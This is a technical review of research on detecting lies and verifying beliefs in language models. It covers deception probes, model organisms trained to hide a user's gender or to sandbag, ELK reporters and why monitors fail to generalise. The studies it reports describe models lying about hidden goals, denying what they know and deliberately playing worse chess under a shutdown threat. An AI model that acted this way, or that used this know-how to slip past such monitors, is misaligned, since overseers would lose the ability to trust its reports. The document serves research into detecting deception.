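They checked for belief in two ways. First, they discarded every response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. But because they had trained the models on chains of thought, a model could have learned to write such reasoning without holding the belief. Second, they therefore gave the gender and mathematics organisms new tasks in which the belief matters but the question doesn't mention it. One task was to translate a sentence into French, where the verb ending depends on the user's gender. An organism that believed its user was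 female wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked.

On tasks like these, the gender organisms acted on the trained belief 60% of the time with the older Qwen version and 78% with the newer one. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. The belief was relevant to the tasks but not strictly necessary, so even a model that fully held it might not reach 100%. This is good evidence of the broad reliance that separates a belief from a reflex, but it covers only six of the 13 organisms, because the other seven passed only the check on their chains of thought.

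Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It learns from fragments of factual statements that follow honest or deceptive instructions, and averages its scores over the whole answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the word "yes" or "no" when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied.
- The Unrelated Questions classifier asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
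- The chain-of-thought judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reasoning and the answer and rates its confidence that the answer is a lie.

For comparison, the researchers tested the detectors on about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, given under prompts that either told the model to be honest or gave it a reason to lie. All four detectors tended to do better on the more capable of the 31 models. The next table gives the median balanced accuracy of the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought, both on prompted lies and on the trained organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so chance is 0.5.

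| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms.

The Apollo probe failed partly because of its threshold. Its balanced accuracy was almost at chance, but its AUROC was still 0.75. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, and that setting did not suit the new answers.

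A simple change of encoding doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers trained each detector from scratch on every organism. But the detectors learned from prompted lies, and a model may represent lies differently when they come from fine-tuning.

Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret into the prompt of an ordinary Qwen model to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the behavior. The Apollo probe and the Unrelated Questions classifier were at chance here too, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail on this kind of secret even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its lower score on the trained gender organisms probably comes from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have produced a weaker belief than the prompt did, or changed how the model represents lying, but this comparison doesn't show which.

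A later study makes it less likely that the belief was missing. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more complex probes on about 163,000 varied conversations and tested them in the same hidden-goal setting. In one comparison, two organisms denied having the same goal, but only one had it. The researchers removed the chain of thought so that the text did not show which organism was lying, yet a probe separated the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995. The activations therefore contained a signal that the earlier detectors had missed. That signal could mark the goal as the model's own without being a belief that the denial is false, but it is hard to explain if the organisms had learned only a reflex.

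### Why verifying a belief is circular

To label a statement as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore include only lies that some method can expose. If a model held a belief that no current method could reveal, its lies about that belief would be missing from the test set, so the test would overstate how well detectors work.

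The way beliefs are verified also favors detectors that use the same evidence as the verification. Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose chain of thought revealed the belief, and their best detector reads the chain of thought. Its score of 0.82 is therefore a poor predictor of how well it would do on a model whose written reasoning left the belief out.

A probe can also mislead when it is used to check whether a model believes its own answers. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, had Qwen 2.5 32B infer the gender of bloggers from 400 posts, and it was wrong on 29% of them. When they trained the model on its wrong answers, its honesty on unrelated questions changed about as much as when they trained it on its correct answers. One possible reason is that the model didn't know the answers were false and had only learned to link certain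 questions with certain outputs. To check this, they selected 34 persuasive wrong answers and applied a probe to the activations from just before the model began reasoning. The probe identified the blogger's true gender in 74% of these cases. But they had trained the probe on the bloggers' true genders, so, as in the example of the uncle, it may have extracted information that the model didn't act on. The 74% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of these answers that the model believed to be false.

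How much this circularity matters depends on what people want from a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be one of several tools for auditing a model. It may detect something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehavior, as long as this helps auditors find problems, so researchers can test it on organisms that behave badly without proving what those organisms believe. The strong hope is that a detector will support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". These claims require verified beliefs, and a detector that tracks a correlated state can't support them.

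Cooney and colleagues think current methods fall far short of the strong hope but could still meet the weak one. The much better scores in *Telling FIBS* support the weak hope more than the strong one, because Hollinsworth and colleagues also had to assume that training had given the organisms the beliefs in question.

### The belief changed with the context

A probe can also seem to fail because a prompt changed the model's belief and made the old label wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether role-play has this effect. They used 10 historical figures, such as Darwin, and 5 general types from past eras. For each of these 15 characters, they wrote 120 false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

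They tried several ways of making Llama 3.3 70B adopt a character. Some used only the prompt, which either described the character or included up to 32 biographical questions and answers. Others changed the model, either by fine-tuning it on 300 in-character answers or by a more thorough form of character training. For comparison, they also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

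The researchers rescaled the truth probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, then measured how far the relevant false statements moved up this scale. They also tested the model's behavior. In one test, they asked the model if it was sure of a false claim it had already made. In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama.

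| Training | Change in probe score | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Thorough character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row involves no historical character, so it uses different false statements. Its probe score is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, whose scores changed the most.

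Prompting changed what the model said but hardly changed the probe's scores. The model fine-tuned on 300 answers identified itself as the character 98% of the time, yet it usually gave up the character's false claims when challenged, often while still speaking in character. This looks like supposition or performance rather than belief. Thorough character training had a deeper effect, and it also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

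These results matter for the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested by prompting the model to play characters such as a flat-earther, because the prompts might have changed the model's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues' results on the same Llama model make this unlikely when the character comes from a prompt alone. Von Klinski and colleagues object that the role-play study put the false statements in the user's turn, which leaves unclear whether the model would have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with the statements in the model's turn, but the model still hadn't written them.

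Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the question by defining a lie as any answer that contradicts what the default assistant believes. They chose this definition because a false answer can harm a user whatever the model believes when giving it. It suits a detector of false answers, but a belief detector that correctly reported a changed belief would be marked wrong.

A truth probe is also a risky way to test whether a belief has changed, since it may track a correlated state instead. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track likelihood or coherence, so the behavioral tests are important. The probe scores and the model's behavior agree only loosely. The model stood by about 27% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation above average, and about 7% of those one standard deviation below.

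A conversation can have larger effects than a character prompt. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a statement represented as true at the start can be represented as false a few turns later, or vice versa. This happened to statements related to the conversation, while the representations of general facts mostly stayed the same. A changed belief would explain this selectivity better than a general change of encoding. But steering along the same direction had very different effects at different points in the conversation, so the direction's function may have changed too. The paper suggests that the model was playing a role cued by the conversation. To find out whether its belief had changed, researchers would need to test whether it still relied on the statement after it stopped playing the role.

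### The belief is encoded differently

Let *v* be the difference between the average activations for true and false statements in the old context, and *v′* the same difference in the new one. A probe that reads the direction of *v* separates true from false statements in the new context by

$$\frac{v}{|v|} \cdot v' = |v'|\cos\theta$$

where *θ* is the angle between *v* and *v′*. If the two have the same length, a turn of 60° halves the separation. At 90° nothing is left, and beyond 90° the probe ranks false statements above true ones. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a formal version of this result for a probe that learns to recognize shapes in one color and is then tested on another. A reversed ranking is therefore not proof of a correlated state, because a large enough turn of the truth direction also produces one.

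Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how such vectors change in direction and length when the prompt includes a relevant text, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. They tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt told the model to support or refute a claim. For each claim, with and without the text, they subtracted the activations just before a false response from those just before a true one.

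The two vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and much closer in direction in the middle layers, though they never coincided. In later layers, the angle stayed about the same or grew again, depending on the dataset. Adding a text generally made the vector longer, most clearly in the middle layers, but by the last layer the results were mixed for every model except Llama.

The angle grew most when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, contradicting text turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did. Contradicting text is also the most likely to have changed the model's belief, so the larger angle may reflect a change in belief as well as a change in encoding.

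Another problem is that the angle between the vectors doesn't depend on which response is true. For any one claim, the true response either supports or refutes it, and swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both vectors and leave the angle unchanged. The angle therefore measures how a text changes the difference between supporting and refuting a claim, which includes the model's preparation for its answer. Adarsh and colleagues also trained probes that could tell true responses from false ones, most accurately in the middle layers, but that doesn't change what the angle measures.

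A changed encoding and a correlated state can also be two descriptions of the same geometry. In Bürger and colleagues' account of negation, plain true and false statements differ along *t_G* + *t_P*, and negated ones along *t_G* − *t_P*. If these components are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 2, the cosine of the angle between the two combined directions is

$$\frac{1^2 - 2^2}{1^2 + 2^2} = -0.6$$

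so the angle is about 127°. One could say that the word "not" turns the truth direction by 127°, or that the probe followed a second state, the association between two names. Both descriptions predict the same scores. The second is better only if association is a state in its own right. One sign of this would be that the model also represents it when "Paris" and "France" appear in a list that makes no claim.

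As in Jayabahu's experiments, fitting a new probe can show that the information is still readable, but this would be true on either description. A new probe is more useful for distinguishing changed encoding from lost information. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models that had become less likely to refuse harmful requests. At one position in the prompt, an old probe for harmfulness showed 0.38 of the original separation, while a new one showed 0.67. The paper attributes part of the drop to changed encoding and part to a loss that refitting can't recover. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model trained on coding, where an old probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 and a new probe scored 0.792. According to the paper, such a gap doesn't cleanly separate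 rotation from lost information.

Beliefs and their encoding can also change together. After thorough character training, Sturgeon and colleagues' new probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the original probe. Both the old and new probes showed the model giving more credence to the character's false beliefs. The model's behavior confirmed that it had also lost confidence in modern truths, but only the new probes detected this loss.

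### The threshold is in the wrong place

A new prompt format can raise or lower all of a probe's scores by the same amount. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old cut-off no longer separates true statements from false ones. Moving the cut-off by that amount fixes the problem.

Sturgeon and colleagues found a shift of this kind when they applied a probe trained on plain text to text in a chat format. The general level of the scores changed, but the probe still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 at the Llama layer they used. At some earlier layers the ranking fell to chance, so a new threshold would not have helped there.

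AUROC avoids this problem only if researchers calculate it separately for each context. Suppose a probe gives true statements a score of 2 and false ones −2, and a new format adds 5 to every score, making them 7 and 3. Each format has an AUROC of 1. When the two are combined, true statements in the old format (2) rank below false ones in the new format (3), so the AUROC falls to 0.75 and the probe would seem to have lost information.

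The way researchers set a threshold can greatly change a probe's reported detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code did not match the described method. The method was to average the scores within each reply and set a threshold that only 1% of ordinary replies would exceed. The code instead pooled the scores of all the tokens in those replies and set the threshold at the top 1% of tokens. With the correct calculation, the detection rate on role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

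In an invented example, 95 of 100 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and the other 5 have 4 tokens each, all scoring 0.8. A cut-off just above 0 flags only 20 of the 19,020 tokens, or about 0.1%, but it flags 5% of the replies. To flag at most 1% of replies, the cut-off must rise above 0.8, and the probe then misses every lie with a lower score.

In the real case, the probe, its scores and the test data were the same, so the 23-point difference is not evidence about which internal state the probe tracks. A threshold can also be unsuitable when the code is correct. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, notes that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may give a very different false-alarm rate on real users' messages.

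### Fine-tuned lie detectors

Several of these causes may have contributed to the failure reported in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in August 2026. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to read transcripts of their own conversations and say whether they had lied. These detectors are whole language models, not linear probes. Fine-tuning can change how they process the text, and researchers don't choose which internal states the detectors use.

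The researchers collected lies in 12 settings. To establish what a model believed, they asked it a question neutrally, then asked again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. In one case, the model played a public relations representative and denied a criminal conviction that it had confirmed when asked neutrally. In another, a chess-playing model chose a weaker move because the prompt threatened to shut it down if it played too well. GPT-5 reviewed the labels and changed about 25% of them.

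Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On new types, the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. More varied training data didn't help. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, a star marked the answer the model should choose. The model chose a wrong answer with a star, then justified it without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the justification has no information about the star's effect, the model is making up a plausible reason and has no contrary belief to detect. Consistent with this, models detected lies better when asked about "the AI" in a transcript than when asked about themselves. But the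 researchers suggest this could also be because a model asked about itself may stay in character.

Their second explanation is that some of the labelled lies were reflexes, since an unsure model may change its answer because of how a question is worded, without intending to mislead. GPT-5's review changed 46% of the labels in a setting where models judged their own earlier answers, which gives this explanation some support. This explanation and the first are both versions of the missing-belief problem, and in both cases the detector learns from labels that don't record what the model believed.

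The third explanation is that the pressure changed the belief. A model may believe different things about a product recall while it plays a company's representative. The researchers think this could explain why detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues' results are evidence against this explanation for roles assigned only by a prompt, although they tested historical beliefs, not claims about a company.

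A misplaced threshold is an unlikely cause, because Hopkins and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. A change in how beliefs are encoded is harder to assess, because the detectors have no fixed direction for the encoding to shift away from.

Unlike the other cases in this section, the experiment also contains evidence that detectors failed because they tracked correlates of lying. Many honest and dishonest examples came from different prompts, so a detector could learn to recognize the pressure to lie instead of the lie. Transfer depended on how similar two settings looked. A detector trained on models denying an ability in one kind of task also worked on the chess setting, where the lie again involves pretending to be less able, but detectors trained on other types of lie almost always failed on underperformance. Hopkins and colleagues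 conclude that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting. That is the best-supported explanation of the difference in transfer, but a detector that reads the whole transcript can pick up such cues from the words alone, so the result doesn't show that a linear probe on the same conversations would rely on them.

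## Tests of which state a readout follows

To find out which internal state a probe or reporter reads, researchers need tests where a belief and a correlated state would produce different results. Alternatively, they can look for a training method for readouts that favors the belief from the start.

### Disagreement tests

A disagreement test starts with a list of states that a readout might follow. For each pair, researchers build inputs on which the two states imply different answers, and score the readout on those inputs alone. Building and labelling the inputs is the hard part, but a few are enough. Suppose a readout matches the state it follows 90% of the time. On 20 inputs where the belief and another state imply different answers, it will match the belief about 18 times if it follows the belief, and about twice if it follows the other state.

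Adding "not" to a claim can help show whether a truth probe follows belief or subject matter, because it reverses the claim's truth but leaves its subject unchanged. *Social Priors* (2026) uses this test on versions of Qwen3-32B that each treat one of four sets of claims as true and the other three as false. The researchers fitted a truth probe on the original model and applied it unchanged to these versions. A high score for a version's own claims could mean that the version believes them, or only that the probe responds to subject matter from that version's training. In all 12 cases where the researchers could run the test, adding "not" lowered scores for a version's own claims and raised them for the other three sets. This is evidence against the probe following familiar subject matter, but not against it following what the training documents assert, because "not" reverses that too.

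### A test for common belief

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) mentions that probes might confuse truth with other properties, such as how many people believe a statement. Testing for this confusion requires four kinds of statement. The answers in the third column are guesses that a survey would have to confirm.

| Statement | True? | Do most people believe it? | Probe for the model's belief | Probe for common belief |
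|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | high | high |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no | low | low |
| Bats can see | yes | no | **high** | **low** |
| Bats are blind | no | yes | **low** | **high** |

After the survey, the researchers would check what the model believes. They could ask it about each statement several times in neutral wording, and set tasks that depend on the answer, such as predicting whether a bat will react to a silent moving shadow. If the model shares the misconception, they should drop the item, because the model's belief then matches the common one. They also need to match the last two groups for length, negation and likelihood, since a difference in any of these could produce the result.

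They would then run the probe on the last two groups alone. A probe that follows the model's belief would have an AUROC near 1, and one that follows common belief would have an AUROC near 0. Both would have an AUROC near 1 on the first two groups.

A probe could pass this test by tracking whether fact-checkers reject a claim, a property closely related to common belief. Experts have to agree that a claim is a misconception before anyone can label it as one, and by then many texts have explained why it is wrong. A model trained on those texts may represent that fact-checkers reject the claim.

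Historical beliefs offer a partial substitute. The role-play study by Sturgeon and colleagues also included true statements that people in the character's time accepted. In the Llama model fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers, these scored 0.86 on the study's scale from false (0) to true (1), while false claims that were accepted at the time scored 0.43. People accepted both groups of claims, so the probe must also respond to truth or something correlated with it. Acceptance explains little of why the false claims scored as high as 0.43, because falsehoods the character would have rejected on the same topics scored nearly as high.

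Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a direction for acceptance in the character's time, and its cosine similarity with the truth direction was −0.003. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The comparison can help to rule out that the truth direction tracks what people in Darwin's day believed, but not that it tracks what scientists now accept, because today's scientists agree with all the labels.

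Every disagreement test has two limits. Researchers can't build cases for a candidate they haven't thought of, and the unexplained probe failure that von Klinski and colleagues found on Gemma 4 suggests that such candidates exist. Researchers also can't label cases they can't judge. Jayabahu recommends fitting truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts when labelled deceptive examples exist, but people can't provide those labels for a plan that is too complicated for them to follow.

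### Changing a state and watching the behavior

Other tests examine what a state does inside the model. A simple one checks whether a readout predicts behavior it was not trained on. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes probes trained on outside collections of true and false statements and tested on a model's own answers. The probes' scores predicted whether the model would retract an answer. The paper suggests that such probes may track what the model believes, which can differ from the truth. However, a probe for how familiar an answer seems might also predict retractions.

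A causal test changes the state, by steering or by swapping in activations from another input, and checks whether the model behaves as if the facts were different. If it does, and random changes of the same size have much less effect, the edited activations influence the behavior. This rules out the possibility that the probe reads only information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

A state can influence a system's behavior without being the system's own belief, as another version of the SmartVault example shows. In this version, the system has moved the diamond to a safe. Researchers find a state that seems to record this, change it from "in the safe" to "on the pedestal", and see the system send a guard to the pedestal. The state could be the system's own belief about the diamond, or its view of what the thief believes, because a thief who thinks the diamond is on the pedestal will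 go there. Researchers would need to observe a wider range of behavior to tell which it is.

| What to check after the change | If the state is the system's own belief | If it is the system's view of what the thief believes | If it is the answer the system is about to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the system sends a guard | pedestal | pedestal | safe |
| Where it sends a robot to clean the diamond | pedestal | safe | safe |
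| Where it expects the thief to look | may change | pedestal | safe |
| Where it says the diamond is | pedestal | safe | pedestal |

If the results match the second column, the state meets much of the broad "use" requirement for belief. But correlated states often lie along overlapping directions, so a single edit could change several of them and produce the same results.

Failed edits are also hard to interpret, because the network may keep a second copy of the information, as in Jayabahu's game, or recover it from earlier tokens.

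### The belief-action gap in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared decoded beliefs with actions in a maze. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. At each step it saw the whole grid as text, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four moves. The experiment covered 200 runs and 3,194 moves.

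The researchers trained probes to read the model's position, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open. Combining the three gave a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the maze. They also inferred from the model's moves how much it seemed to value each state. The belief-action gap is the value that the model gives up by not making the best move under its decoded belief:

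$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[V(s,a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[V(s,a)\big]$$

Here *q* is the decoded belief, *a* is the move the model made, and *V(s, a)* is the inferred value of the state that move *a* leads to from state *s*. Suppose *q* gives an 80% probability that the model is in cell A and a 20% probability that it is in cell B. Moving up is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and moving right is worth 0 from A and 1 from B. The expected value is 0.8 for moving up and 0.2 for moving right, so a model that moves right has a gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Knowing the exact cell would raise the best expected value by another 0.2, from 0.8 to 1, because the model could then always choose the move worth 1.

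Okcu and colleagues measured both quantities twice, once by forcing a move before any reasoning and once after the reasoning.

| Average over all moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the exact state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to the decoded belief, even though that belief became vaguer. In states not seen in training, the probes placed the model within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning but only 60.8% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures come from how the model turns information into action rather than from missing information. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it.

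The gap depends on two estimates, and both are uncertain. The inferred values predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing, so part of the gap may come from wrong values. The decoded belief is also doubtful, because the prompt contains the whole grid and the probes may read a copy of it. Probe accuracy may drop after reasoning only because the last three reasoning tokens, which the probes read, no longer hold the position. The model could still look up the position in the prompt.

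Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by adding a sentence to its reasoning saying that its second-favorite move was correct. The model always switched to the second-favorite move if it had assigned a probability below 70% to the move it would otherwise have made. If that probability was at least 95%, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

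Edits to the activations had much less effect. Pushing the activations along a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at one layer for up to 12 of the last reasoning tokens produced the intended move at most 20.8% of the time. These edits targeted the choice of move, so they don't test whether the model uses the position that the probes read. To test that, researchers would have to change the decoded position and check whether the model moves as if it were in the new cell.

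### Preferences built into training

If labels can't separate ARC's direct translator from its human simulator, training could add a penalty that does. It would then minimise

$$\text{loss on the labels} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

where λ is a positive number. Since the two reporters have the same loss on correct labels, the one with the smaller penalty wins. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that always falls more heavily on the human simulator. For each idea, they tried to describe a possible predictor that would defeat it.

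The first proposal was to penalize complexity. A human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, while a direct translator only has to define human concepts in terms of the predictor's variables. But the translator may grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size is fixed. If the simulator takes *S* bits to describe and the translator takes *k* bits for each of the predictor's *N* variables, the penalty favors the translator only while *N* < *S*/*k*. With invented figures of a billion bits for *S* and 100 for *k*, the limit is 10 million variables, which a predictor that describes a room atom by atom could easily exceed.

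Christiano and colleagues thought a penalty on computing time was more promising, because the simulator has to infer a whole scene from the video, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The penalty fails if the inferences needed in training are easy, since the simulator then needs little extra computation. They left open whether a clever training set could make those inferences hard enough.

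Another idea uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The human simulator needs the video, which the predictor produces last, while the direct translator needs only the computation up to the point where the diamond's location is determined. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing a reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads.

In the counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and decides only later whether to steal it. Once the predictor has computed the effect of the rigging, a reporter can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe depends on later events. A reporter that outputs "safe" as soon as it can establish either that people will believe the diamond is safe or that it is safe does less computation than an honest one, so it receives a smaller penalty. Mallen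 and colleagues' rule of probing the earliest informative layer rests on a similar idea, so it could fail in the same way if a model computes an observer's view before it computes the truth.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes several that rewarded reporters for being sensitive to the predictor's state. If two plans lead to the same video, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, a human simulator gives the same answer for both and a direct translator gives different answers. Rewarding varied answers therefore seems to favor the translator.

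A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers. If a person watching the video would think the diamond had a 70% chance of being safe, the reporter answers "yes" 70% of the time. Its answers vary with the activations but have nothing to do with the diamond. They still fit the training labels, because people were sure of the answer in the training cases.

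Other proposals have counterexamples of a similar kind.

| Proposal | Why it might favor honest reporters | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A translator depends on the details of one predictor | A simulator that checks for the expected predictor and talks nonsense if it finds another |
| Penalise inconsistent answers | A simulator may report obvious tampering but miss it in a nearly identical case | A reporter that works out which answers will look consistent to people |
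| Penalise sudden changes in the answer | A simulator's answer flips when tampering becomes just too fast to see | A predictor in which small changes mean a lot, like adding "not" to a sentence |
| Edit the predictor until the answer changes, then check that the other answers still make sense | Editing what a translator reads should have realistic effects | A reporter that detects the edit and simulates a person imagining the change |
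| Keep reporters that agree with each other | Honest reporters should agree | A group that contains no honest reporters |

These counterexamples describe ways a predictor might work, but nobody has shown that real networks work this way. They show that a penalty isn't guaranteed to work, but one could still help in practice. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in every case.

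Some entrants proposed training the reporter on judgments from better and better evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead learn to simulate an evaluator slightly better than the best one in training, who could still be fooled. Marking each judgment with the evaluator's quality removes that shortcut. But the Alignment Research Center expects the reporter would then model how the judgments were produced, and behave badly at any quality level with no judgments in the training data.

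*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The method conditions a model on different levels of oversight quality during training, and in deployment it is meant to give the answers that would suit an ideal evaluator. An ideal evaluator is outside any range of oversight that people can supply, so ARC's objection applies directly.

### What the 2026 impossibility result proves

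Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables affect which others. Some variables are facts about the world, some are an agent's decisions, and one is the reward. An arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it decides.

In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent judges whether code is correct and earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches a human engineer's best guess. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. They call an agent an evaluation simulator if it gives the engineer's best guess instead. This concept generalizes ARC's human simulator.

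They prove two main results about agents that earn the highest possible reward:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that stays optimal under all changes in the environment is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method is indifferent between all agents that do equally well.

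The first result generalizes the earlier point that systematic labeling errors favor the wrong readout. The second generalizes the tie between ARC's two reporters. If the engineer judges every piece of training code correctly, an honest agent that knows the answers and an evaluation simulator both earn the full reward. Training could produce either one, and the simulator would fail on bugs the engineer would miss.

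The title therefore overstates what the theorems prove. The second theorem shows that training *may* go wrong, but not how often. It also doesn't cover methods that favor some successful agents over others, as most real methods do. Even a linear probe with a penalty on large weights has such a preference, though not for belief. ARC's penalties fall outside the theorem for the same reason, so the only evidence against them is ARC's separate counterexamples.

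In another respect, the result is stronger than ARC's argument. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so the agent has nothing to translate. Evaluation simulators remain possible even then, so translating perfectly between human and machine concepts would not by itself solve the problem.

### Choosing the training data and the directions

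Researchers can choose data that makes the intended state easier for a probe to find, though they usually can't guarantee that the probe will follow it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of data matters. They trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B to tell whether a factual sentence came after an instruction to be honest or one to be dishonest.

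The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROCs, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording accounted for 71.0%. What these probes detect therefore depends mostly on the contrast the researchers write into the instructions.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They tested the probes on ten datasets of replies the model had written itself.

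| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The biggest gain came on a dataset in which the model is pushed to contradict facts it knows. The standard probe scored 0.374, below chance, and a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

The average of 0.797 is too high because the researchers chose each specialised probe by its results on the test data. In tests on artificial data, specialised probes often beat the standard one when the researchers knew the kind of deception in advance, but in monitoring it may be unknown. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to match their probes to the threats they expect, which leaves unexpected threats uncovered, as disagreement tests also do. The experiment also doesn't measure how much accuracy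 the probes lost by learning from inserted sentences instead of the model's own replies.

Another option is to choose among the directions in existing data. Yoo and Skapars greatly improved their role-play probe by restricting it to about 15 principal components. They started with none and repeatedly added whichever of 100 components most raised the AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset, stopping when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. A monitor for an unknown kind of deception can't be built this way, because there are no labelled examples to guide the search.

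Their alternative needs no such labels. A language model describes each component from its most extreme training examples and rates it. No component scored above 6 out of 10, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in both rounds. This recovered 78% of the labelled search's improvement on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging, the dataset least like the role-plays.

This method can reject a component that plainly tracks the setting of a story or the style of a reply. It has trouble distinguishing two states that always occur together in the training data. If every character who lies in the role-plays also has something to gain, a component for lying and a component for having a motive would produce similar lists of examples, and a reader couldn't tell them apart from their descriptions.
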